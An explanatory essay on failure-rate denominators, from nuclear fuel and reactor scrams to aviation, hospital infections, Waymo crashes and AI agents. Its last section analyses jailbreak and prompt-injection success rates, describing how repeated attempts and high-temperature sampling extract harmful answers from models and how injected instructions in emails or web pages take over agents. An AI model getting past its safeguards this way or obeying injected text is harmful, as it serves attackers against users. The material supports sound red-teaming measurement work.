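For CANDU reactors, the IAEA treats the two methods as identical. These reactors refuel throughout the year without shutting down, so none goes the year without refuelling, and the first two denominators in the four-reactor example are the same. The third is close to them because a CANDU bundle stays in the core for only 12 to 20 months, so the bundles discharged in a year equal 60% to 100% of those in the core. The IAEA uses the number of bundles loaded during the year as the denominator.

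The methods give the same answer only if the average stay in the core is exactly one year. At Pickering, where the loading figures imply a stay of about 590 days, the failure rate per bundle in the core would be 38% lower than the rate per bundle discharged. That difference is small compared with the roughly fourfold one for PWRs.

The choice of method affects how the two reactor types compare, because it changes the PWR rate but not the CANDU rate. Per million discharged rods, the PWR rate in 1994–2006 was 25 times the rate for Canadian CANDU reactors. With the PWR core rate of 18.2, the factor falls to about five, mostly because a PWR rod spends about four years in the reactor.

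### Averaging over several years

A single year's refuelling can give a misleading estimate of how long assemblies stay in a reactor on average. In 2006, Japan's BWRs had 20,828 assemblies in their cores and reloaded only 1,952. At that pace an assembly would stay for nearly 11 years, so the reactors probably replaced fewer assemblies than usual that year. Their discharge rate was 7.6 rods per million, ten times the core rate, and both rates were based on one leaking assembly.

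Combining several years helps, but the order of the arithmetic matters. The IAEA adds up the failures, adds up the exposure, and then divides:

(D₁ + D₂ + …)/(N₁ + N₂ + …).

The alternative is to work out a rate for each year and average the rates. Suppose a reactor discharges 20 assemblies one year and 180 the next, and one leaks in each year. The yearly rates are 50 and 5.6 per 1,000, which average 27.8. Overall, two of the 200 assemblies leaked, which is 10 per 1,000. The average is nearly three times the overall rate because it gives the 20 assemblies as much weight as the 180.

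Averaging failure rates across countries also gives a different figure from pooling their assemblies. In 1994–2006, the number of leaking PWR assemblies per 1,000 discharged was 20.9 in the United States, 8.8 in France, 16.0 in the rest of Europe, 10.6 in South Korea and 0.5 in Japan. The simple average of those five rates is 11.4, but the IAEA's world figure is 13.8, mainly because the United States had the most PWRs and a high failure rate. The simple average is useful for judging how a typical country performs, but it doesn't give the share of the world's assemblies that leaked.

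When everything is added together, one bad event can raise the overall rate. At Browns Ferry 2, an American BWR, 63 assemblies leaked in a single cycle. Leaving them out lowers the American BWR rate for the whole period from 5.4 to 4.3 per 1,000.

### The latest world rates

The IAEA's *Review of Fuel Failures in Water Cooled Reactors (2006–2015)*, published in 2019, divides by discharged fuel. Its world averages for the decade are:

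| Reactor type | Leaking assemblies per 1,000 discharged | Leaking rods per million discharged |
|---|---|---|
| PWR | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| BWR | 2.4 | 32.1 |
| WWER-1000 (the larger Russian design) | 21.5 | 69.7 |
| CANDU, all countries | 0.11 | 4.59 |

The review also prints the old core formula, which could confuse readers, but its PWR figures indicate that the denominator is discharged rods. Multiplying 7.1 leaking assemblies per 1,000 by the review's average of 1.3 leaking rods in each, then dividing by about 250 rods per assembly, gives 37 leaking rods per million discharged, very close to the published 36.7. Dividing by all the rods in the core would give about a quarter of that.

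The CANDU figures are less consistent. At 37 elements per bundle, a rate of 4.59 per million implies about 1.5 failed elements in each failed bundle, but the review gives an average of 1.0. Part of the gap may come from Cernavoda 2 in Romania, where the 52 bundles that failed in 2008 contained 80 failed elements.

The PWR assembly rate was about half the 1994–2006 rate of 13.8, and by 2015 it had fallen to 2.0. Among BWRs, Europe had 83.5 leaking rods per million discharged and the United States had 20.0. European rods would have had to stay in the reactor four times as long as American ones for the core rates to be equal, so this time the ranking almost certainly doesn't depend on the method.

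The IAEA also converted its BWR rates for 1987–1994 to the discharge method, so continuity is no longer much of a reason to keep using the core inventory for those reactors. The data are less complete for some countries. Japan's end in 2010, before the Fukushima accident led Japan to shut down its reactors.

The IAEA's *Fuel Failure in Normal Operation of Water Reactors* (2022) collects 21 papers from a meeting in December 2020. It does not replace these averages, and its foreword refers readers to the two earlier reviews for the agency's analysis of failure data. The IAEA did not edit the papers and says the contributors are responsible for the views in them, so readers should check which denominator each paper uses before comparing its rates with the table.

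## Counting per operating hour, per trip or per demand

A fuel rod that stays in a reactor longer has more time to wear through, so the failure rate per rod depends on hours of use. In many other fields, engineers divide failures by operating hours, because damage from wear, heat or continuous running builds up with use. A pump that runs all year has nearly nine times as much opportunity to fail as an identical one that runs for 1,000 hours, so a rate per pump would make the busier one look badly made.

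Operating hours work less well as a denominator when the danger comes from particular events, such as take-offs, or when a device is mostly on standby for emergencies. Airlines and safety engineers therefore also count failures per trip and per demand.

### What a million hours between failures means

The basic measure of failure over time is the hazard rate. It is the chance that an item which has lasted until now will fail in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval:

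h(t) = f(t)/(1 − F(t)).

Here F(t) is the share of items that have failed by age t, and f(t) is how fast that share is growing. Items that have already failed drop out of the denominator because they can't fail again. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, gives a simple way to estimate the hazard rate. If 1,000 devices are still working after one year and two of them fail in the next 720 hours, the hazard rate at that age is 2/(1,000 × 720), or 2.8 failures per million hours.

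The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate λ, as in the earlier formula for fuel bundles. The average life is then 1/λ. Engineers call this the mean time to failure, or the mean time between failures (MTBF) if they repair and reuse the equipment. For electronics, where λ is tiny, they often give the rate in FITs, or failures per billion device-hours. An MTBF of a million hours corresponds to 1,000 FITs.

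A mean time to failure of a million hours is 114 years, and nobody expects a disk drive to last that long. The figure describes a large group of drives over a short part of their lives. If 1,000 of them run for a year, about nine should fail. The figure can be accurate for the first few years and still be useless for predicting when the drives will wear out. Even if the hazard rate stayed constant, only 37% of the drives would reach the mean, since e^(−1) is 0.37.

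For most products, the failure rate doesn't stay constant. NIST describes a "bathtub" curve, in which the rate starts high while manufacturing faults show up, stays flat for most of the product's life, and rises as parts wear out. *Reliability terminology*, a glossary from the chip maker Texas Instruments, uses FITs and MTBF for the flat part.

Disk drives may not have a long period of constant failure rate. Schroeder and Gibson (2007), in *Disk failures in the real world*, collected replacement records covering about 100,000 drives. The makers' datasheets gave mean times to failure of 1 to 1.5 million hours, so 0.58% to 0.88% of drives should fail each year. Owners commonly replaced 2% to 4% a year, and up to 13% on some systems, and the replacement rate climbed steadily with age. Some of the gap comes from the numerator, since an owner may replace a drive that its maker would call healthy.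 One maker found nothing wrong with 43% of returned drives. But taking 43% off a replacement rate of 3% leaves 1.7%, still about double the highest datasheet rate.

If the hazard rate changes with age, an hourly rate needs to be reported with the ages it covers. In a NIST example, car fuel pumps run for 800 hours a year and 30% fail within five years. On the same life curve, 48% of the survivors would fail in the next five. That is about 88 failures per million hours in the first period and 162 in the second, so a single rate for all ten years would be wrong for both new and old pumps.

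### Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours

A scram is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the rate of unplanned scrams to help decide how closely to supervise each reactor. The formula is in NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), a reporting manual that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, developed with NRC staff:

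indicator = 7,000 × unplanned scrams while critical/critical hours.

Both totals cover the previous four quarters. A reactor is critical when it is sustaining a chain reaction, so the hours it spends shut down don't count.

The multiplier of 7,000 makes the result easier to read. A reactor that is available 80% of the time runs for about 7,000 hours a year, so an indicator of 2 means roughly two scrams in a year of operation. American reactors now typically run for more than 90% of the year. A reactor that runs for 92% of the year and has three scrams scores 2.6.

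A score of up to 3.0 is "green" and brings no extra supervision. A reactor is "white" above 3.0, "yellow" above 6.0 and "red" above 25.0, which means unacceptable performance. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the first threshold identifies reactors that are unusual for the industry, and the agency generally set such thresholds so that about 95% of plants would be green. The other two come from models of accident risk and are roughly the scram rates that would add one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 to a reactor's yearly chance of core damage.

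In NEI's worked example, a reactor has two scrams in 7,456 critical hours, a rate of 1.9 per 7,000 hours. Two quarters later, it has five in 8,568 hours, a rate of 4.1, and its rating has moved from green to white.

If a reactor has fewer than 2,400 critical hours in four quarters, its indicator is shown as "N/A", because a small denominator can make the rate misleadingly high. The operator still reports the scrams and the hours. NEI doesn't explain the choice of 2,400, but one scram in fewer than 2,333 hours would score above 3.0, the first threshold, so the cutoff prevents a single scram from moving the indicator to white.

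The main dispute has been about whether the numerator should include manual scrams, which operators trigger by hand. Some industry representatives argued that counting them could make operators hesitate when they should scram the reactor. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for NEI, still treats the original as the primary indicator for reactor trips. It proposes abolishing a companion indicator, which counts scrams with complications and has no denominator, on the grounds that the main count already includes those scrams.

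### Flights, hours and kilometres

Take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing make up about 6% of a 90-minute flight but usually account for more than half of the fatal accidents in Boeing's annual summaries, which is the case for counting accidents per departure. Suppose a short-haul airline and a long-haul airline each have one accident per five million departures, and their flights average 1.5 and 9 hours respectively. Per flight hour, the long-haul airline would look six times safer, even though its crews take off and land no more safely.

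Distance favours long flights even more. British government figures for the 1990s give the number of deaths for three kinds of transport in three ways:

| | Deaths per billion passenger journeys | Deaths per billion passenger hours | Deaths per billion passenger-kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 117 | 30.8 | 0.05 |
| Car | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |
| Bus | 4.3 | 11.1 | 0.4 |

Flying was almost three times as dangerous as driving per journey but about 60 times safer per kilometre. Dividing the rate per journey by the rate per kilometre gives the average journey length, about 2,300 km by air and 13 km by car. Few people choose between those two journeys, so neither ratio is much help to a traveller.

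A fairer comparison gives the plane and the car the same trip. Assume that a flight carries the full 117 deaths per billion journeys however short it is, while a car's risk grows with distance. The two are then equal at 117/3.1, or 38 km. On a 500 km trip, driving would be about 13 times as dangerous as flying. (This leaves out the drive to the airport, and motorways are safer than the average road.)

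Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long preferred to measure a passenger's death risk per boarding, which is the number of passengers killed divided by the number who boarded. He objects that the rate of fatal accidents per flight hour changes when flights get longer, even if they get no safer, and that it treats an accident that kills one passenger out of 300 the same as one that kills all 300. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Barnett and Jan Reig Torra put the worldwide risk at one death per 13.7 million boardings for 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 for 1968–1977.

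Death risk per boarding is a good measure for passengers. It is less useful to engineers, because whether an accident kills one person or 300 can depend on luck, and a near-disaster with no deaths adds nothing to the numerator. Flight hours remain a sensible denominator for parts that wear during cruise, such as engine bearings.

### How certification spreads a take-off risk over a flight

Aircraft certification uses flight hours even for dangers that last seconds. Under the US rule for large aircraft, a catastrophic system failure must be "extremely improbable". In the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, this means an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Manufacturers calculate this average by dividing the chance of the failure on a flight of typical length by the number of hours in that flight.

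Suppose a fault matters only during take-off and has a five-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash each time. If the aircraft's flights average one hour, the risk is five in a billion per flight hour, which is too high. If they average ten hours, it is 0.5 in a billion per flight hour, which is low enough to pass. A passenger runs the same risk from the fault on either aircraft, because each flight has one take-off.

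The defence of the rule is that it limits how many accidents a whole fleet has in a year. The limit is based on a historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those attributed to aircraft systems. Dividing that tenth among an assumed 100 or so possible catastrophic failures per aircraft gives a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each. For a given number of flying hours, the ten-hour aircraft makes a tenth as many take-offs, so the fault will cause fewer crashes. The hourly rate has to be multiplied by a flight's length to give the risk of that flight.

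### Protection that may never have to work

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil, describes a rarely used refinery valve that sticks open. Nobody notices until someone urgently needs to close it. Engineers call this a hidden failure. Hours without an accident are weak evidence that such a valve works, since it may have been stuck for most of them. Its owner needs to know the chance that it will fail on the next demand.

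IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the average probability of failure on demand for protection that has to act no more than once a year. For systems that act more often or run continuously, it uses dangerous failures per hour. Each of its four safety integrity levels has a range for each measure.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
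|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The limits in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, and 10,000 hours is a little over a year. A device at the limit of level 1 fails on one demand in ten. If it faces one demand a year, it lets through an average of one accident in ten years, or about one in 88,000 hours. This is close to the other column's limit of one in 100,000 hours, so the levels roughly match at one demand a year, where the two modes meet.

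For a device with hidden failures, the chance of failing on demand depends on how often somebody tests it. If faults arise at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours finds and fixes them, the chance that the device is broken grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. Its average is

λT/2.

Suppose a shut-off valve develops dangerous faults at a rate of 5 per 10 million hours. With yearly tests, it fails on about one demand in 460, which is in the range for level 2. With monthly tests, it fails on about one in 5,500, which is in the range for level 3. (The standard has other requirements too.) The hourly fault rate is the same under both schedules, so it doesn't show the benefit of the extra testing.

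This calculation overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. Suppose the same valve, still tested yearly, has to act every day. Multiplying 365 demands by 1 in 460 predicts 0.8 accidents a year, but the valve develops a dangerous fault only about once in 230 years. The 1 in 460 figure applies only if a fault stays hidden until the next yearly test. Here the next day's demand will reveal the fault, probably by causing an accident, and somebody will then repair the valve. Each fault therefore causes about one accident however many demands there are, so the hourly rate is the right one to use.

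Plenty of equipment needs both a per-demand and a per-hour failure rate. An emergency generator, for example, can fail to start or break down while running. If it fails on 0.5% of starts and then at 0.1% per hour, it has a 2.9% chance of failing to start or breaking down during a 24-hour blackout. Eliminating every failure to start would remove only about a sixth of that risk.

### When fewer hours make the rate worse

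Dividing by exposure makes heavy and light users comparable, but it also hides the benefit of reducing exposure. Infections from urinary catheters are an example. A catheter gives bacteria a way into the body, and each day it stays in adds to the risk. American hospitals therefore report infections per 1,000 catheter-days, counting every day that each catheter was in place.

Suppose a group of wards has 10,000 patient-days, 5,000 catheter-days and 10 infections in a year. The staff then start removing catheters that patients don't need, which cuts catheter-days to 2,500 and infections to 7.

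| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 10 | 7 |
| Per 1,000 catheter-days | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Per 1,000 patient-days | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Three fewer patients have been infected, but the official rate has risen by 40%. This can easily happen in practice because staff tend to remove catheters from healthier patients, which leaves them in the patients who were already more likely to get an infection. A hospital could therefore lower its official rate by leaving unnecessary catheters in.

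Wright and colleagues made this argument in *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections: Denominator Matters* (2011) and favoured patient-days for judging programmes that reduce catheter use. Patient-days have the opposite weakness, because a hospital with many intensive-care patients needs more catheters and would look worse than a maternity clinic even if its nurses handled each catheter perfectly.

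Reporting both rates solves most of the problem, because they are connected by the share of patient-days on which a patient had a catheter:

infections per patient-day = infections per catheter-day × catheter-days per patient-day.

In the example, that share fell from 50% to 25%. A reader with all three figures can tell that the hospital used far fewer catheters, that each remaining catheter carried more risk, and that patients were better off overall. The same breakdown works wherever people can choose how much exposure to have.

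### Crashes per million miles

For driverless cars, the usual denominator is miles. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance.

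Waymo's *Safety Impact* explains how the company estimates the human benchmark. The estimate starts with police-recorded crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, which excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice, which is correct because the denominator includes both cars' miles.

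Finally, Waymo raises the benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. If Waymo does this by dividing by 0.68, the benchmark without the correction would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74%. Some correction seems fair, since Waymo has to report even minor contact. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges the true share may vary by city.

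The city figures, which run to March 2026, suggest why the weighting matters.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 |
| All five | 0.71 | 3.91 |

Human drivers are 3.6 times as likely to have an injury crash per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Miles are partly a stand-in for events such as crossing an intersection or passing a cyclist, which are much more frequent on some miles than others. Waymo also does best at intersections. By June, it had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers.

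The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, in an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that injury crashes were 81% lower, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'.

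Critics object more to which human drivers Waymo is compared with than to the arithmetic. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that an average fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on today's roads, which the average driver does represent. Someone deciding between a robotaxi and a new car with an attentive driver would need a stricter benchmark.

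The rate also depends on whether empty miles are counted. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If that were true everywhere, Waymo's rate per mile with a passenger would be about 1.3, twice the published figure but still about a third of the human benchmark. This figure better measures the effect of replacing private car trips, because the empty miles are extra traffic. A rate per unit of exposure doesn't show changes in the exposure itself, whether a cut in catheter-days or an increase in driving.

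Empty miles may also make the rate per vehicle-mile misleadingly low. An empty car can injure only people outside it, while a human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be hurt. Waymo also publishes a measure that avoids this problem, crashes in which an airbag opens in any vehicle. By March, its reduction on that measure was also 82%.

Crashes can also be counted per ride. Infobae reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and 50 million miles a quarter is about 3.8 million a week, or nearly eight miles per ride, including miles driven empty. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is about five injury crashes per million rides. (Infobae's own figure of two million miles a week is too low to fit the quarterly total.) A passenger would probably find the rate per ride easier to use, but it would rise if people took longer rides, even if the driving stayed the same.

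Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give a separate rate for fatal crashes.

### Failures per minute of human task time

Software doesn't wear out, but a rate over time still suits some AI failures. Mishra, Rao and colleagues proposed using failure rates and mean time between failures for AI in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (2024), and applied them to status records from services such as OpenAI's. These measures suit outages, since a service is either up or down at any hour. They work less well for AI agents, because a faster agent would have more failures per hour just by doing more work.

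Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a different measure of time, how long a human would take to do the same task. The idea came from Kwa and colleagues' results on research-engineering tasks, where agents did worse the longer a task would take a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time fitted the results well. One would expect this if a long task is a series of smaller ones and an agent has to get through all of them.

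Under this model each agent has a half-life, T, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Its success rate on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T).

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. The half-life is appealing when choosing a denominator because one number would describe an agent on tasks of every length.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same kind of data with the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because a more flexible model always fits at least as well. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI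 model, at around 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37.

With the extra parameter, the success rate becomes 2^(−(t/T)^k). For three workers who each complete half of all one-hour tasks, the formula gives these success rates:

| Task length for a human | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
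| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The constant rate underestimates failures on short tasks and greatly overestimates them on long ones. For the same agent, a failure rate per minute calculated from eight-hour tasks would therefore be much lower than one calculated from six-minute tasks.

Clustering could produce a falling hazard rate even if agents don't get more careful as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of its tasks and four hours on the rest, with a constant hazard rate in each group. It would complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour ones. If the overall rate were constant, completing 45% of one-hour tasks would imply completing only 20% of two-hour ones. Nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks would come from the group with the longer half-life. As with cheating rates, a company would then learn more from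 separate rates for each kind of work than from an average.

The models' predictions differ most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of up to 52 seconds, while the Weibull with k = 0.6 implies only about three seconds. METR, the evaluation group behind the original data, uses a log-logistic curve, which fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Testing an agent on many short tasks is a better way to check for 99% reliability than extrapolating from its failures on long ones.

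## Counting jailbreaks per attempt or per goal

A plant's owner can estimate how many demands a shut-off valve will face, because that number depends on the plant around it. For an AI model's safeguards, it depends on the attacker. If the model refuses a harmful request, the attacker can send it again, reword it or try a different technique, and needs only one harmful answer.

Researchers usually summarise jailbreak tests with an attack success rate (ASR). In most papers this is the share of goals achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Papers also differ in how many attempts each goal gets. The ASR is a one-shot rate if each goal gets a single attempt, and an at-least-one-of-K rate if a goal counts as achieved when any of K attempts succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often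 compare one kind of rate with the other to draw conclusions about which model is safer or which attack is stronger.

They treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as a harmful response, which goals attackers have, what attackers can do, and how testers combine the results of several attempts. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and both tests measure them accurately ("measurement validity"). A medical trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part. In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova et al. (2024) had gone further, arguing that researchers generally should not compare these rates across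 time, settings or systems.

### 392 chances against one

Huang and colleagues reported that a new jailbreak method achieved 89% of goals on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model Meta released in 2023, while an established method achieved 31%. The new method varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each goal, the researchers tried 49 combinations of settings and took eight responses from each, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate program judged whether it was harmful. The established method used 500 steps to search for text to add to the request, then took one response.

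If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98.

This is the formula that converts a failure rate per part into a rate per whole unit, with attempts in place of parts. A technique that fails on 99 of 100 attempts could therefore score far above 31%.

The limits for parts and wholes apply here too. An at-least-one-of-K rate can't be lower than the average one-shot rate or higher than K times that average. A score of 89% over 392 attempts could therefore come from any one-shot average from 0.23% to 89%. The established method's 31% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the published figures which method works better on a single attempt.

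Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives the established method 392 attempts, using the versions of the added text from 392 of its 500 steps. If the original comparison is defended on the grounds that 392 ordinary responses may take an attacker less time or money than one long search, the rates should be per hour or per dollar.

To measure how much the extra attempts had contributed, they repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, taking 49 responses to every request under every combination of settings. One setting was temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random as it rises. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts climbed steadily with temperature. Most of the new method's advantage on that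 model seems to have come from combining random settings with many attempts. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more with temperature, so the settings made some difference there even without repeated attempts.

### Sending the same request 50 times

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak techniques on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per goal. For their baseline, they sent each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later gave the baseline 50 attempts too. On Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2.0, repeating the unmodified requests achieved 83% of the 160 goals. The published baseline for the same model, with one attempt per goal, was 31%. The best of the 17 techniques had a published rate of 88%, give or take four points, and most of the others were below 60%.

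Llama 2 is an old model, and the 88% came from a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. A high temperature also makes responses less coherent, and the judge had 50 chances per goal to mistake a garbled response for a harmful one. A judge that made this mistake on 1% of responses would record a false success on about 39% of goals, even if the model never said anything harmful.

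For any model, a technique that gets 50 attempts per goal should have to beat 50 plain repetitions of the request, because almost any technique looks effective against a baseline of one attempt.

### Equal averages and unequal goals

Let pᵢ be the chance that a single attempt at goal i succeeds. The one-shot rate is the average of pᵢ over all the goals. If attempts are independent, the at-least-one-of-K rate is the average of

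1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K.

Two systems with the same one-shot rate can have very different rates after many attempts, depending on how the chance of a successful jailbreak varies across goals. All three systems below have a one-shot rate of 2%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every goal | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 4% for half the goals, none for the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% |
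| 100% for one goal in 50, none for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Extra attempts are worth most when every goal has a small chance. They add nothing when a goal is hopeless or already certain.

The Llama 2 experiment is an example. As the temperature rose, success became less likely on many goals, but more of the near-hopeless goals gained a slight chance of success. The average hardly changed. Over 49 attempts, however, raising a goal's chance from zero to 1% per attempt adds 39 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, while lowering it from 60% to 40% makes almost no difference.

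Testers who keep separate results for each goal can calculate the rate for any K up to the number of attempts they made. If c of n attempts at a goal succeeded, the estimate for that goal is

1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K),

the counterpart of the all-of-k formula from the customer-service test τ-bench. One success in 100 attempts, for instance, gives a 10% estimate for ten attempts. Someone who has only the average over all goals can't do this calculation.

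### Accidental exposure and persistent attackers

The one-shot rate suits cases where a person or agent meets a failure once or by accident. A person may ask a single careless question and accept the answer. An agent may read a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it and never visit it again. Putting instructions in the material a model reads is a form of prompt injection. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) treats a jailbreak as the special case of prompt injection in which the user supplies the instructions to get past the safeguards.

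Counting per attempt also doesn't require choosing K, and it can still distinguish two models after enough attempts have broken both on every goal.

The one-shot rate badly understates the risk from an attacker who wants one particular answer and can keep trying, because a model that refuses 99 times and complies on the hundredth has still given them that answer. A better measure is the success rate per goal, at the number of attempts the attacker can make. That number depends partly on the developer, who may suspend an account after a handful of suspicious requests. In that case, a rate for 392 attempts exaggerates the danger.

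Sometimes both rates describe the same event. Suppose an attacker sends one hostile email to each of 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, and each email has a 1% chance of taking over the agent. Each recipient faces a 1% risk, while the attacker can expect about ten successes and is almost certain of at least one if the agents fail independently.

Results from public contests also vary widely with the denominator. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reported a 100% attack success rate for a contest run by Gray Swan, apparently meaning that contestants broke every agent. The same contest had one policy violation per 25 chats, or 4%. In another Gray Swan contest, described by Dziemian (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model failed at least once, so the share of models broken was 100% and can't be used to rank them. Gray Swan also published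 a rate per attempt for each model, which can rank them but depends on how the contestants behaved. The rate rises when people repeat an attack they know works and falls when they move on to a harder goal.

### Results after one, ten and 200 attempts

Some developers now publish both kinds of rate. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt-injection results by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

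Figures for both single and repeated attempts are available for two other models, Claude Opus 4.5 (in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). The last column below shows what the conversion formula would predict if every goal were equally hard and attempts were independent.

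| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction for equal goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (computer use, no safeguards) | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |

Every observed rate is below the prediction, and most are far below it, so some goals must be much harder than others. The Opus 4.5 results fit a simple mixture in which 63% of goals have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and 37% have no chance. That would give success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%.

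The other 37% of goals may still be achievable. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt, none of the three figures would change by more than half a percentage point, but after 10,000 attempts the attacker would have achieved about 86% of the goals instead of 63%. An attacker who learns from refusals might do even better, since the formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

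Schneier on Security's figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%.

The card also compares Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% after one. This comparison is sound despite the different numbers of attempts, because extra attempts can only raise a rate. Opus 5's one-attempt rate therefore can't be above 2.0%, which is lower than Sol's rate on the same test. The same argument doesn't work for 89% against 31%, because the method with the higher score also had more attempts.

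OpenAI's own tests rank its models in the reverse order of Anthropic's card, with GPT-5.6 Sol worst instead of best. The card's 15-attempt rates were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's per-attempt rates for indirect attacks, which are hidden in material from a tool, as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

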